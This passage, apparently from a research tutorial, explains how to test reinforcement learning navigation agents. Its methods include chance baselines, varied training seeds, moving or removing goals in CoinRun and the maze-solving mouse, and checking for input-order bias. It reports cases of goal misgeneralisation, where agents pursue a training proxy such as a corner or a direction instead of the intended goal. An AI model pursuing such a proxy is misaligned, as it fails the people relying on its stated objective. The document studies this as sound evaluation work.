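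In the version with four identical walls, the agent cannot tell which corner is near the platform, so the best it can do is try one corner after another. The classifier labelled about 25% of the paths as direct, 25% as corner tests and 50% as circling. These shares match how often the platform was near the first corner the agent tried, near the second, or near one of the last two, so all the "direct" paths were lucky guesses. In a box with two colours arranged symmetrically, where only two corners were possible, lucky guesses made up 50% of the paths. A tester therefore needs to compare an agent's share of direct paths with the share that guessing would produce in the same box.

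This classifier would not work unchanged in a room without a goal, since a direct path is by definition a path to the platform. The tester would need to define new types, such as "goes to a corner and stays", and label new examples by hand. Errors matter most for rare types. If the classifier mistakes 10% of other paths for circling, an agent that never circles will appear to do so in 10% of its runs.

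### Analysing long runs

One label per path is too coarse for an agent that does many things in one run. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied such agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 cells. The agent sees only the 9-by-11-cell area around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Cows live in patches that run out and slowly refill, so the agent has to move on and come back later. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. Each episode uses a new landscape and lasts until the agent dies or reaches 100,000 steps.

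The researchers trained the agents for three billion steps, then stopped all learning and recorded their behaviour in landscapes they had never visited. Plots of the paths showed that an agent first made loops out from its starting point and back, each in a new direction, until it had covered most of the landscape. After that, it mostly went straight from one known food patch to another.

The researchers measured the agent's turning angles and step sizes over a moving window of seven steps. A clustering program then used these measurements, without labelled examples, to divide the paths into short-range, mid-range and long-range movement. Short-range movement was common near food, and mid-range movement often occurred when predators were present. A tester could use this method in an empty room to find when an agent stops searching and starts doing something else, such as circling.

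The researchers then used logistic regression to find out why an agent returned to one patch and not another. They examined 7,978 decisions by five agents, looking at the situation 50 steps before the agent ate. The regression estimates how much each variable raises (positive coefficient) or lowers (negative coefficient) the odds of a choice.

| What had happened at the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
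| More time had passed since the last visit | about −0.6 |
| The agent had seen more cows there | 0.53 |
| It had misjudged its own position more there | 0.09 |
| It had met predators there more often | −0.09 |
| It had eaten there more often | −0.08 |
| It had drunk there more often | 0.01 (could be chance) |

The agents therefore did not choose patches at random, and the time since the last visit and the number of cows mattered most. But together the variables explained only a modest part of the choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.12, where 0 would mean they explained nothing. The paper also describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the printed coefficient is −0.06, which would mean a mild preference against them, so the direction of this effect is unclear.

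Researchers could apply the same regression to the agent's behaviour in an empty room, using other variables, such as the directions of the nearest wall and the top-right corner, to see which better predicts its next move.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe the work for a wider audience in an article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. The exploratory loops surprised them because nothing in the reward specifically encouraged exploration, and they found the loops only by analysing paths tens of thousands of steps long. They also warn that it is very hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans. An agent walking towards food may have planned its route, or it may be deciding where to go at each step.

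### What chance would produce

These measurements mean little without a comparison. The simplest is a random walker, which chooses each move with equal probability. In the long run, it spends equal time in every cell of the 11-by-11 room, so it is in the top-right corner less than 1% of the time. But 40 of the 121 cells are beside a wall, so it spends about a third of its time there even though it has no tendency to follow walls. That share is somewhat lower in a short run that starts in the middle, so the tester should simulate random walkers with the same starting position and number of steps as the agent.

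An untrained network need not behave like a random walker, so it provides a different comparison. Many of Liu and Borisyuk's untrained agents barely moved. If the tester always picks the most likely action, an agent whose untrained network makes "up" slightly more likely than the other actions will walk to the top wall and stay there. This looks purposeful, but a trained agent that does the same may have learned nothing relevant. Running several untrained networks is useful because each starts with different random settings.

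Another comparison uses places that should not matter to the agent. Animal researchers do this in water maze probe trials. In *Stratification of radiosensitive brain metastases based on an actionable S100A9/RAGE resistance mechanism*, a cancer study that included a memory test, researchers counted how often each animal crossed the platform's old position and the matching positions in the other three quarters of the pool. A tester can likewise count visits to all four corners of a room, because an agent that tends to visit corners in general will also visit the top-right one often.

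Agents can also cross a place on the way to somewhere else. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes, many of them to reach a yellow line. They then made the agents choose between two objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem, and recorded which one each agent reached first. To measure how often an agent would reach an object first by accident, they put an invisible object in a maze with the yellow line. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line in about 20% of runs.

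An agent that always wants the gem will therefore reach it first in only about 80% of runs, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek count 80% as a full preference. The same figure helps with mixed results. If an agent heads for the gem in a share q of runs and for the line in the rest, it reaches the gem first in a share

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

An agent that reaches the gem first in 65% of runs would thus be heading for it in 75% of them.

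The researchers also needed to know whether an agent could still navigate at all. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a randomly moving one took 96. Averages can mislead here too, because a few agents did well in more than half of the mazes and got stuck in the others. Such an agent could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4.

### How many runs, rooms and agents

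If the tester always picks the most likely action, the agent will take the same path every time it starts from the same cell of the same room, so a hundred such runs provide no more information than one. If the tester instead samples each action from the policy's probabilities, the paths will differ, but they still show only what the agent does from that starting cell.

In a small room, the tester can try every starting cell. Even so, the 121 starts in an 11-by-11 room may reveal only a few different behaviours, because if the policy is deterministic and has no memory, two paths that meet in a cell stay together. After trying every cell, the tester learns more by changing the room. An agent that always moves five cells up and five right will reach the corner from the middle of an 11-by-11 room, but will stop short of it in a 15-by-15 room. If the agent faces in a particular direction, the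 tester should vary that direction too.

Testing a single agent is enough to find out what a particular downloaded agent does. To find out what a training method tends to produce, the tester has to train several agents independently, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a single rat, whose behaviour may not be typical of rats.

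In one of their examples, about 5% of the agents trained with a common algorithm did very badly. A sample of ten agents would include none of these about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). It takes 59 agents to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Likewise, if none of ten agents circles the room, as many as a quarter of all agents trained the same way might still do so.

Averages across agents can also be misleading. If half the agents go to the top-left corner and half to the top-right, their average final position is the middle of the top wall, where none of them went. Patterson and colleagues therefore distinguish confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval shows how precisely the tester knows the average, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows. A tolerance interval covers a given share of agents, such as 90%, and it stays wide if the agents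 differ.

Recording many paths can't make up for having few agents. The 7,978 decisions in ForageWorld came from only five agents. The regression allowed for some agents returning to patches more often than others, but assumed that cows and predators affected all five equally. Its results are good evidence about those five agents, but weaker evidence about others trained the same way.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek show how much agents can differ when only the seed changes. When they offered 100 agents a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, though most still navigated well. The researchers attribute this to how the agents receive colour. Yellow in a digital image is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either colour. Of another 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem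 to a yellow line while still navigating well. A tester who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

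## Removing or moving the goal

A tester who suspects that an agent relies on a shortcut can move the goal or remove it. Researchers have done both with the maze-solving mouse. Only some of the mice show the best-known result, which is running to the corner where the cheese used to be, and the most closely studied mouse does so in only some mazes.

### Goals that stayed in one place during training

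Langosco and colleagues adapted a maze game from Procgen, a collection of simple video games whose levels a program generates. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot, but they put it in the top-right corner of every maze and trained a mouse for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The mouse's network receives a picture of the maze and has no memory of earlier steps. They then put the cheese back at random spots and ran the mouse without further training. It ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

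When only the position of the cheese changed, the mouse still found its way through the corridors to a distant corner, so it had not lost the ability to navigate. Turner reports in *Maze-solving agents* that a network trained with the cheese in the corner square never goes out of its way for cheese. According to Turner, the cheese never mattered to the network's decisions during training because going to the corner was always enough.

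The result was similar in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. An agent that runs to the end will pick up some coins by accident, so the researchers calculated how often it would reach the end without the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents did so less often than predicted, so the agents may not have ignored the coin entirely. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error.

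The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and carried on through it every time, as an agent that had learned to move right would.

The network also has a "critic", a separate output that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When the wall was passable, the estimate was highest just before it, but the agent kept going. The policy had therefore learned to move in a direction rather than to reach the place the critic had learned to value.

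Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain what their agents did. They describe the CoinRun agent as following a direction and the mouse as heading for a location, but they did not test the mouse with anything like the passable wall.

Another experiment, in a different game, changed the number of goals instead of their position. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward.

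### A mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* studies a different mouse, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 block at the top right. The cheese was often not in the corner itself, so this mouse could not succeed in training just by walking there. A commenter on the forum post of the same name, which preceded the paper, made this point against the idea that the mouse had only learned to go to the corner.

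The researchers wanted to know which way the mouse would turn at a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. They proceeded as follows:

1. They picked 10,000 mazes at random, with the cheese anywhere, and ran the mouse once in each.
2. They discarded the mazes without a decision square.
3. They discarded the mazes with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 block, because they wanted to know about unfamiliar positions.

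This left 5,239 runs in which the mouse had to choose, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The forum post shows many mazes in which it did not, a selection that gives a "somewhat slanted view" of its behaviour, according to a footnote.

The other 28.6% of runs include trips to the corner and some runs in which the mouse went to neither destination. The paper does not count the latter separately. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a post about the same network, describes such cases as very rare.

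The success rate also depends heavily on where the tester puts the cheese. The same post reports that the mouse found the cheese in only 40% of 1,000 mazes measuring 15 by 15 squares, with the cheese always in the bottom-right corner. The author used this size because the mouse hardly ever succeeded in 25-by-25 mazes with the cheese in that corner. A single success rate for "cheese moved" therefore means little unless the tester also reports the cheese positions and maze sizes.

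### What predicted the choice

The team then looked for features of the maze that predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the mazes, checked its predictions on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits. They started with 11 measurements, most of them distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top-right corner or block. Some were straight-line distances and others were numbers of steps through the corridors.

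Six of these measurements, used alone, predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". But many of them rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. When the researchers refitted the regression on 2,000 different splits, only three distances had an effect in the same direction every time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
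- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The longer any of these distances was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. The paper's results for different combinations show how much each distance contributes:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Both distances from the decision square to the cheese | 75.9% |
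| Cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Cheese to corner, and steps from the decision square | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, and straight line from the decision square | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

With all three distances, the share of wrong predictions falls from 28.6% to 17.6%. Some errors are unavoidable, because the mouse chooses its actions partly at random and ran only once in each maze.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. A footnote to the forum post gives an example. In one maze, the mouse detours four squares to pick up the cheese on its way to the corner. In another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't detour two squares. In a third maze, it heads for the corner even from a square three above the cheese.

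The two distances from the decision square are so closely related that either one predicts almost as well as both together. This makes it hard to tell whether the mouse responds to the number of steps or to how close the cheese looks, which was one of the questions Turner asked forecasters.

The researchers are confident that the number of steps to the cheese affects the mouse's choice. When they edited a maze to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. They are less sure that the straight-line distance from the decision square matters. In a second set of 10,000 runs, including that distance did not improve some of the predictions.

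The researchers also tested 13 networks, including this one, on about 550 mazes each. The networks had trained with cheese blocks ranging from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. All 13 found the cheese less often when it was more steps away, and also when it was farther from the corner. Only nine found it less often when the straight-line distance from the decision square was greater.

A fourth distance, from the decision square to the top-right block, dropped out during the analysis. Its effect had contradicted the team's forecast, and they now regard that effect as a statistical artefact. Used alone, the straight-line version of this distance gives 70.8% correct predictions, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

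These are mostly correlations, and the size of the maze may explain part of them. Cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, where the routes are also longer and the mouse has more chances to go wrong. The 11 measurements did not include maze size. A tester could separate the effect of the cheese's distance from the effect of maze size by comparing different cheese positions in mazes of the same size.

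### Mazes without cheese

The team also removed the cheese from 100 mazes without changing the walls, then mapped the normalised path probability from the start to each open square. The squares with high values lay along the route from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner, and values tended to be lower farther from that route. This suggests that, by default, the mouse tends to head towards where the cheese used to be.

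This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers removed the cheese to reduce variation in an experiment on steering the mouse by editing the network's activity, not to study its default behaviour. They do not report how often the mouse reached the corner or how long it stayed there. The only other results without cheese are arrow diagrams of a few mazes, which they used to check another edit.

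A square can also have a high value on such a map even if the mouse rarely goes there, so a tester who wants to know where the mouse ends up should run it and record its position as well.

What the mouse will do once it arrives is also hard to predict. Every training run ended when it reached the cheese, so it never had to act after searching the whole block and finding nothing. Its behavior there would be weak evidence of what it had been heading for. Its path to the top right is better evidence because it resembles what the mouse did in training.

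The mouse does not always reach the corner. In one of the paper's mazes, it stopped well short. The team at first treated such cases as exceptions to a choice between cheese and corner, but later decided that those two destinations did not fully describe the mouse's behaviour.

One comparison in the study nearly combines both tests. In the same 100 mazes, the researchers put the cheese in each open square in turn and recalculated the path probability to that square. The mouse was more likely to go to a square when it contained cheese, even if it would not normally approach that square. The cheese also drew the mouse more strongly than any of the edits to the network did. The mouse therefore has a default direction, but cheese can pull it away.

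### What each test can show

Consider three imaginary mice that all head for the top-right corner when there is no cheese. The first ignores cheese, the second takes cheese only near the corner, and the third takes cheese wherever it is. A tester runs each of them without cheese, then with cheese at the end of a side branch:

| Mouse | No cheese | Cheese on a branch near the corner | Cheese on a branch far from the corner |
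|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores cheese | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Takes cheese near the corner | Corner | Cheese | Corner |
| Takes any cheese | Corner | Cheese | Cheese |

Without cheese, the three mice behave identically. Removing the goal shows where an agent goes by default, but not how strongly the goal would have competed with that default. A tester who ran only this test might conclude that the third mouse had learned the wrong goal, even though it would fetch the cheese in any maze that had some.

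Moving the goal makes the agent choose between the two destinations, but the tester needs to try several positions, some close to where the goal was in training and some far away. With cheese only on the far branch, the second mouse in the table behaves just like the first. The mouse trained with cheese always in the corner resembles the first mouse. The one trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 block is closer to the second, though it has no sharp boundary beyond which it ignores cheese.

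Moving the goal never reveals what the third mouse does by default. This matters if the agent will sometimes have to work without a goal in view. A delivery robot that goes to its parcel whenever there is one may still drive to the old collection point when there is none.

The run without cheese is also useful as a baseline. Suppose a mouse turns into a side branch with a probability of 0.6 when there is cheese at the end. If the probability is 0.02 in the same maze without cheese, the cheese accounts for nearly all of the 0.6. If it is 0.55, the mouse would probably have gone that way anyway, perhaps because the branch leads up and to the right. The decision square is a good place to make this comparison, since the mouse's later steps can't affect the result. The regression on the 5,239 runs instead predicted whether the mouse eventually reached the cheese, so a mouse that turned the right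 way and then got lost counted as a failure.

### Does the mouse "want" the corner?

"It wants the corner" is a reasonable summary of what the mouse did when it had trained with cheese in a fixed corner. It went to the corner through many different mazes and made no detours for cheese. Neither "it wants the corner" nor "it wants the cheese" fits the mouse that trained with the 5-by-5 block. That mouse went to the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose, but it sometimes passed up cheese only a few squares away.

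The researchers conclude that this network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails. The three distances help predict the mouse's choice, which they would not do if it picked a destination at random. The forum post connects this with shard theory, a proposal that training gives an agent several partly independent drives, or "shards", each of which grows stronger in situations like those where it earned reward. Because the cheese was always near the corner in training, shard theory predicts that the mouse will pursue cheese more readily when it is close to the corner, as the regression found.

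A commenter on Turner's post suggested a simpler account, in which the mouse values going up and to the right and also values reaching cheese. If x is the number of squares from the left edge and y the number from the bottom, the mouse chooses the destination with the higher score:

score = x + y + 10 if there is cheese there.

In a 25-by-25 maze, the top-right corner scores 25 + 25 = 50. Cheese at x = 22 and y = 20 scores 52, so the mouse goes to the cheese. Cheese at x = 20 and y = 18 scores only 48, so the mouse goes to the corner. In general, the mouse takes the cheese if it is fewer than ten squares from the corner, adding the horizontal and vertical distances.

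This simple formula accounts for much of the mouse's behavior. Without cheese, the mouse goes to the top right. With cheese, its behavior depends most on how far the cheese is from the corner. The formula also fits an observation by Peli Grietzer, a member of Turner's team, that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right when the corridors let it get closer to the extreme top right of the picture. Going farther up and to the right gives a higher score, so the cheese has relatively less influence. It is less obvious why this would matter if the mouse were simply seeking the corner of whatever maze it was in.

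However, the formula leaves out the number of steps to the cheese, which does affect the mouse's choice. Its cut-off at ten squares is also too sharp, since the mouse's success falls more gradually as the cheese gets farther from the corner. The commenter who proposed the formula said it was probably oversimplified. Discounting later rewards would account for the number of steps, but it would not explain an effect of straight-line distance from the decision square, if that effect is real.

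To reach the corner, the mouse has to respond to the layout of the corridors. If it only had a habit of moving up or right at every step, with no destination, it would get stuck wherever the route went left or down, as in the C-shaped room.

It is harder to tell whether the mouse seeks the corner or just goes as far up and to the right as the corridors allow, because both lead to the same square in an ordinary maze. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* reports signals inside the network that seem to mean "go up" and "go right". These fit the directional account, but a mouse heading for the corner would also need such signals to choose its turns.

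A version of the passable wall from CoinRun could help here. Mazes smaller than 25 by 25 have a border of extra wall around them, so a tester could cut a corridor through the border from the old corner, leading first up and then right. A mouse that seeks the corner of the original maze should stop where the corridor begins. A mouse that goes as far up and right as it can should continue to the end, as would one that treats the end as the new corner. To tell the last two apart, the tester could make the corridor lead far up but slightly left, so that its end is higher than the old corner but no longer the rightmost part of the maze. The tester would have to decide before the run which square each kind of mouse should stop on, because "the top right" of such a maze could mean more than one place.

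## Removing walls until one choice is left

A mouse crossing a full maze passes many junctions, and a wrong turn at any of them can be mistaken for a preference. A tester can avoid this by removing walls until only one choice is left. In 2018, Dhiman and colleagues did this with two minimal maps, each with two routes to the same goal. Their agent took the shorter route only about half the time, even though its score on ordinary mazes had improved as it trained on more of them.

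### Measuring whether an agent reuses what it has found

The agent navigated three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. At each step, its network received the current image, the previous action and the previous reward. One part of the network processed the image, and another carried information from step to step, so the agent could in principle remember where it had been. The network was a simplified version of a design that Piotr Mirowski and colleagues published in 2017.

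The test for memory described earlier uses the ratio of the agent's first search time to its average return time. If the agent reaches the goal N times in an episode, first at step τ₁ and last at step τ_N, this ratio is

(N − 1) × τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁).

For example, an agent that reaches the goal at steps 300, 500, 700 and 900 has a ratio of 3 × 300 / 600 = 1.5. Dhiman and colleagues added a second measure, the distance the agent travelled on its return trips divided by the shortest possible distance for those trips. A value of 1 means it always took the shortest route. Both measures exclude episodes in which the agent reached the goal fewer than twice, so an agent that often got lost could still score well on both.

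The researchers made the task harder in stages and tested each stage on the same ten mazes:

| What varied | First search time / return time | Distance travelled / shortest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Start | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Goal | Above 1 on average | Above 1 |
| Goal and start | Above 1 on average | Above 1 |
| Goal, start and maze | Close to 1 | Well above 1 |

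In the first two rows, a time ratio near 1 is no cause for concern, because the goal never moved and the agent had learned its position in training. In the next two rows, the agent trained and tested in a single maze where the goal moved between episodes. The agent returned to the goal faster than it first reached it, though not by the shortest route.

The agent in the last row had trained on 1,000 mazes and showed no sign of reusing what it had found. The ten test mazes were among those 1,000, so unfamiliar layouts cannot explain the result. The outcome was the same on 100 mazes it had never seen. Removing the apples made no significant difference either, so the agent was not slow to return merely because it stopped to collect them.

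The earlier rise in average reward had hidden this, because an agent that explores efficiently gets more reward than one that wanders, even if it searches from scratch every time. Increasing the number of training mazes from 100 to 1,000 also brought no significant further gain.

### The Square map and the Goal map

The two measures suggested that the agent did not use its memory of a maze, but they did not show what it did instead. To find out, Dhiman and colleagues tested the agent trained on 1,000 mazes in two very simple maps.

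The Square map is the simplest map with two routes to a goal. In this sketch of such a loop, S is the start, G is the goal and # is solid wall:

```
. . . . . . .
. # # # # # .
. # # # # # .
. # # # # # G
. # # # # # .
. # # # # # .
. . . S . . .
```

The agent reaches the goal in 6 steps if it goes right and 18 if it goes left. There are no dead ends, so an agent that keeps going always arrives, and the informative measure is which way it sets off, not its success rate.

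Over 100 episodes, the agent took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (±12.8). The researchers describe this as no better than random, but they also noticed that the agent moved off in whichever direction it happened to be facing. That is a definite rule, and it produces the same average as guessing. Suppose the agent faces each way equally often and the shorter route is equally often on either side:

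| Strategy | Shorter route when facing it | Shorter route when facing away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first heading | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Choose at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always go clockwise | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Remember the loop | Nearly 100% after a few trips | Nearly 100% after a few trips | Well above 50% |

A tester could separate the first two strategies by grouping the trips by the agent's first heading. Dhiman and colleagues don't report this breakdown, so the evidence that the agent kept its heading comes from looking at its paths.

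Moving straight ahead is a sensible way to explore an unknown maze, which may be why this habit did well in training. The habit was hard to see in ordinary mazes because walls soon forced the agent to turn. On the Square map, the agent's first heading determined its whole route.

The Goal map removes the influence of the agent's starting direction by making it choose a route at a junction, whichever way it faced at first. The agent took the shorter route 42.6% of the time (±35.1), which the researchers again describe as close to random.

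### What the wide interval leaves open

Dhiman and colleagues do not explain what the ± figures measure. If they are margins of error for the average, the true share on the Goal map could be anywhere from 7.5% to 77.7%. That range could not rule out an agent that chooses at random on its first two trips and takes the shorter route on every later one. Such an agent would average 75% in an episode with four trips, like the one the researchers illustrate for the Goal map. On the Square map, where the illustrated episode has six trips, the same agent would average 83%, far above the upper limit of 63.2%.

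However, the margins are too wide for that reading if they come from 100 independent episodes. The usual 95% margin for the average would then be at most about 10 percentage points, even if the agent always took the shorter route in half the episodes and never in the others. The figures more likely describe how much episodes differed from one another. If 35.1 is the standard deviation between episodes, the 95% range for the average on the Goal map is roughly 36% to 49%. In that case, the agent did not prefer the shorter route and may have slightly favoured the longer one.

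The large differences between episodes still need explaining. An agent that flipped a coin on each of four trips would produce a standard deviation of 25 points. A figure of 35 could mean that typical episodes had only about two trips, or that the agent tended to repeat the same route within an episode. An agent that returns by whichever route it found first remembers something, even though it takes the shorter route only half the time. A tester would need the sequence of choices in each episode to tell these explanations apart.

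The training mazes also limit what the two maps can show. Dhiman and colleagues generated the mazes with a method based on depth-first search, which normally produces mazes without loops. Such a maze has only one direct route between any two places, so the agent may never have had to compare two routes to the same goal. The Square map shows that the agent had not learned to do this, but a network of this kind might still be able to learn it. The slow returns on ordinary mazes are better evidence that the agent was not using what it had found, because remembering the way would have earned more reward there.

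### An empty maze in which every method did well

Removing still more walls can make a test less informative. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, compared three ways of choosing the mazes on which an agent trains:

- Random placement puts the agent, the goal and the obstacles in random cells.
- Minimax training uses a second network that builds mazes to make the agent's reward as low as possible. It often blocks off the goal completely.
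- PAIRED, the researchers' own method, also uses a network to build mazes, but rewards it for high regret, estimated by how much better a second agent does in the same maze.

The mazes had 13 by 13 cells inside the outer wall. The agents saw only a patch of 5 by 5 cells and had a memory. After training, the researchers tested five agents per method, ten times each, in mazes that included one called "Empty", with no obstacles at all:

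| Training method | Empty | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Did well | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax | Did well | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | Did well | 0% | 0% |

The agents differed widely in the Labyrinth and the Maze, which required long, winding routes, but not in the Empty maze. Dennis and colleagues had expected the Empty maze to be easy for all the agents, even though it had fewer obstacles than any maze the agents had trained on. One possible reason they give is the agents' limited view. A small patch of open floor looks much the same in an empty room as in a room with obstacles farther away.

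The Empty maze still works as a positive control, a test that an agent should pass if it can function in the unfamiliar scene. Removing an obstacle cannot make a maze harder to solve, so a failure there would have needed an explanation. Success shows only that the agent has some way of searching an open room.

A high success rate can even hide a large gap in the search. An agent that sees two cells in every direction might circle this 13-by-13 room in the third cell from the wall. Each 32-step lap lets it see every cell except the nine in the middle. If the goal is in a random cell, the agent finds it about 95% of the time. A tester who looks only at the score would probably attribute the failures to bad luck.

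An occupancy map would reveal the circling. So would a series of runs with the goal in the middle of the room, because the circling agent would never find it, while an agent that sweeps the floor in rows would. An agent that heads for the goal only after seeing it might succeed or fail, depending on how it searches. The tester should therefore split each path at the point where the goal becomes visible, since the first part shows how the agent searches and the second shows whether it approaches the goal.

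### A preference that depended on the order of the inputs

An agent can also face a single choice in a room without walls, if the room contains several identical targets. The tester can see every path from start to finish and still miss why the agent chose one target over the others, because the reason may lie in how the program presents the scene to the agent.

In *From Vision to Decision*, Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026) tested ways of steering a robot in a simulated arena with two or three targets and no obstacles. They mainly studied a controller modelled on how animals choose between targets, but they also trained a policy by reinforcement learning for comparison. The policy received a list of numbers giving the robot's position and velocity, followed by the relative position of each target. It lost reward in proportion to the robot's distance from the nearest target, except when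 the robot was at a target. The best strategy was therefore to go to the nearest target.

The policy had a perfect success rate, reaching a target in every layout the researchers tried, but it consistently favoured one target when the robot started equally far from several. This bias alone is not a fault, since the targets are equally good. Two of the other controllers had no such bias but failed in some symmetrical layouts because they got stuck between the targets.

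The bias matters when one target is nearer. To check this, the researchers ran saved versions of the policy, taken at different points in training, from 200 random starting configurations. They recorded three things:

- how often the robot went to the target that was nearest at the start;
- where the nearest target stood in the policy's input list;
- where the target that the robot approached first stood in the list.

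An unbiased policy should always go to the nearest target, so if the nearest target appears equally often in each place on the list, the robot's first choice should too. Instead, the policy chose the target listed second. Whether a policy favoured the first, second or third place seemed to depend only on its network's random initialisation, and further training did not correct the bias.

A robot that always goes to the second target on its list will, by chance, pick the nearest one in half of random two-target scenes and a third of three-target scenes. The robot could cross the arena in about a dozen steps, and episodes lasted up to 200, so going to the wrong target wasted only a small part of an episode. This may explain why training didn't remove the habit.

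This fits what happened when Wang and colleagues limited the robot's speed, which made each mistake matter more. The bias shrank after two million training steps but did not disappear. Shuffling the order of the targets at every time step worked much better, because a target's place on the list was no longer informative. Even then, the robot did not always go to the nearest target.

It is unclear how much of that improvement came from shuffling alone, because the researchers may have also limited the shuffled policy's speed. The supplement's text gives the speed limit as 0.3 metres per second and does not mention one for the shuffled policy, but the results caption lists 0.1 for the policy with the speed limit and 0.3 for the shuffled one.

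A tester can check for this kind of bias without altering the scene by listing the targets in every possible order. Two targets have two orders, and three have six. If the robot changes its destination when only the order changes, the list is influencing the choice. If it goes to the same place under every order, the cause is more likely to be in the arena or in the robot's starting position and speed.

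Without this check, a tester could easily misread the paths. Suppose a program always lists two targets from left to right, and the policy favours whichever is listed second. The robot will go to the right-hand target every time, and the tester may conclude that it prefers the right. Moving the targets would not correct the mistake if the program still listed them from left to right.

Shuffling the targets is a simple remedy, but Wang and colleagues point out that it was not obvious. They thought of it only because they had tried to find out how the policy made its choice.

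### How the 2018 result has aged

The percentages from the Square and Goal maps are for one early design trained in one way. Later agents with a similar kind of memory appear to reuse what they find. The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues returned directly to food patches in landscapes they had never visited. Performance fell significantly when the researchers replaced the network with one that had no memory. This is evidence that the agents needed their memory, but it doesn't show exactly what they used it for.

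*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) provides a closer comparison. The agent moved through random 10-by-10 mazes, seeing only the cells next to it. About 30% of the cells contained obstacles, so many mazes probably had several routes. After reaching the goal, the agent went back to the start with its memory intact and tried again.

On 10,000 new mazes, the agent reached the goal 96% of the time. Its paths became shorter over successive attempts, and on the final attempt it scored 0.92 for path optimality, where 1 is the shortest possible path. Dhiman and colleagues looked for this kind of improvement on new mazes and did not find it.

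Differences in training may explain much of this. Li and Liu used an evolutionary method that ranked networks by the length of their last successful path in each maze, which favoured networks that improved with practice. Their agent also started from the same place every time, so it could do well by repeating its earlier moves without the detours, even if it didn't know how the rest of the maze fitted together. Li and Liu warn that short paths and high success rates do not prove that an agent understands direction or distance. Starting the agent from a new cell on its last attempt would be a harder test.

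Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, came closer to testing route choice alone. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in open grids of 5 by 5 cells. Before each test, the network received a record of another agent's exploration of a new grid, including where the reward was. It then had to reach the reward from a given cell. Even when the record contained only a roundabout path, the network took a shorter route in more than 60% of test runs, often through cells that were not in the record.

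The transformer's 60% is not directly comparable to the 50.4% from the Square map, because the two tests have different chance levels. The Square map has two routes, so guessing gives 50%. In Fang and Rajan's grids, a policy that moved at random took a shorter route in only 2% of runs.

The transformer had also learned under easier conditions. The researchers trained it on examples of the best action for each situation, whereas the agent of Dhiman and colleagues had to discover good actions from rewards. Every grid was 5 by 5, although the cells looked different each time, so the network could learn the geometry once and apply it to all later grids. The published results come from the best of five trained networks. The experiment shows that a network with memory can find a route it has never seen, but not how often ordinary reinforcement learning produces such a network.

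Another design tests whether an agent has learned about places it never needed to visit. In *Latent learning* (2025), each maze contains 20 objects. During training, the agent has to go to 15 of them and often passes the other five on the way. The test then sends it to those five, and also to familiar objects from new starting points. The familiar objects help to distinguish an agent that has learned nothing about the five from one that gets lost when it starts somewhere new.

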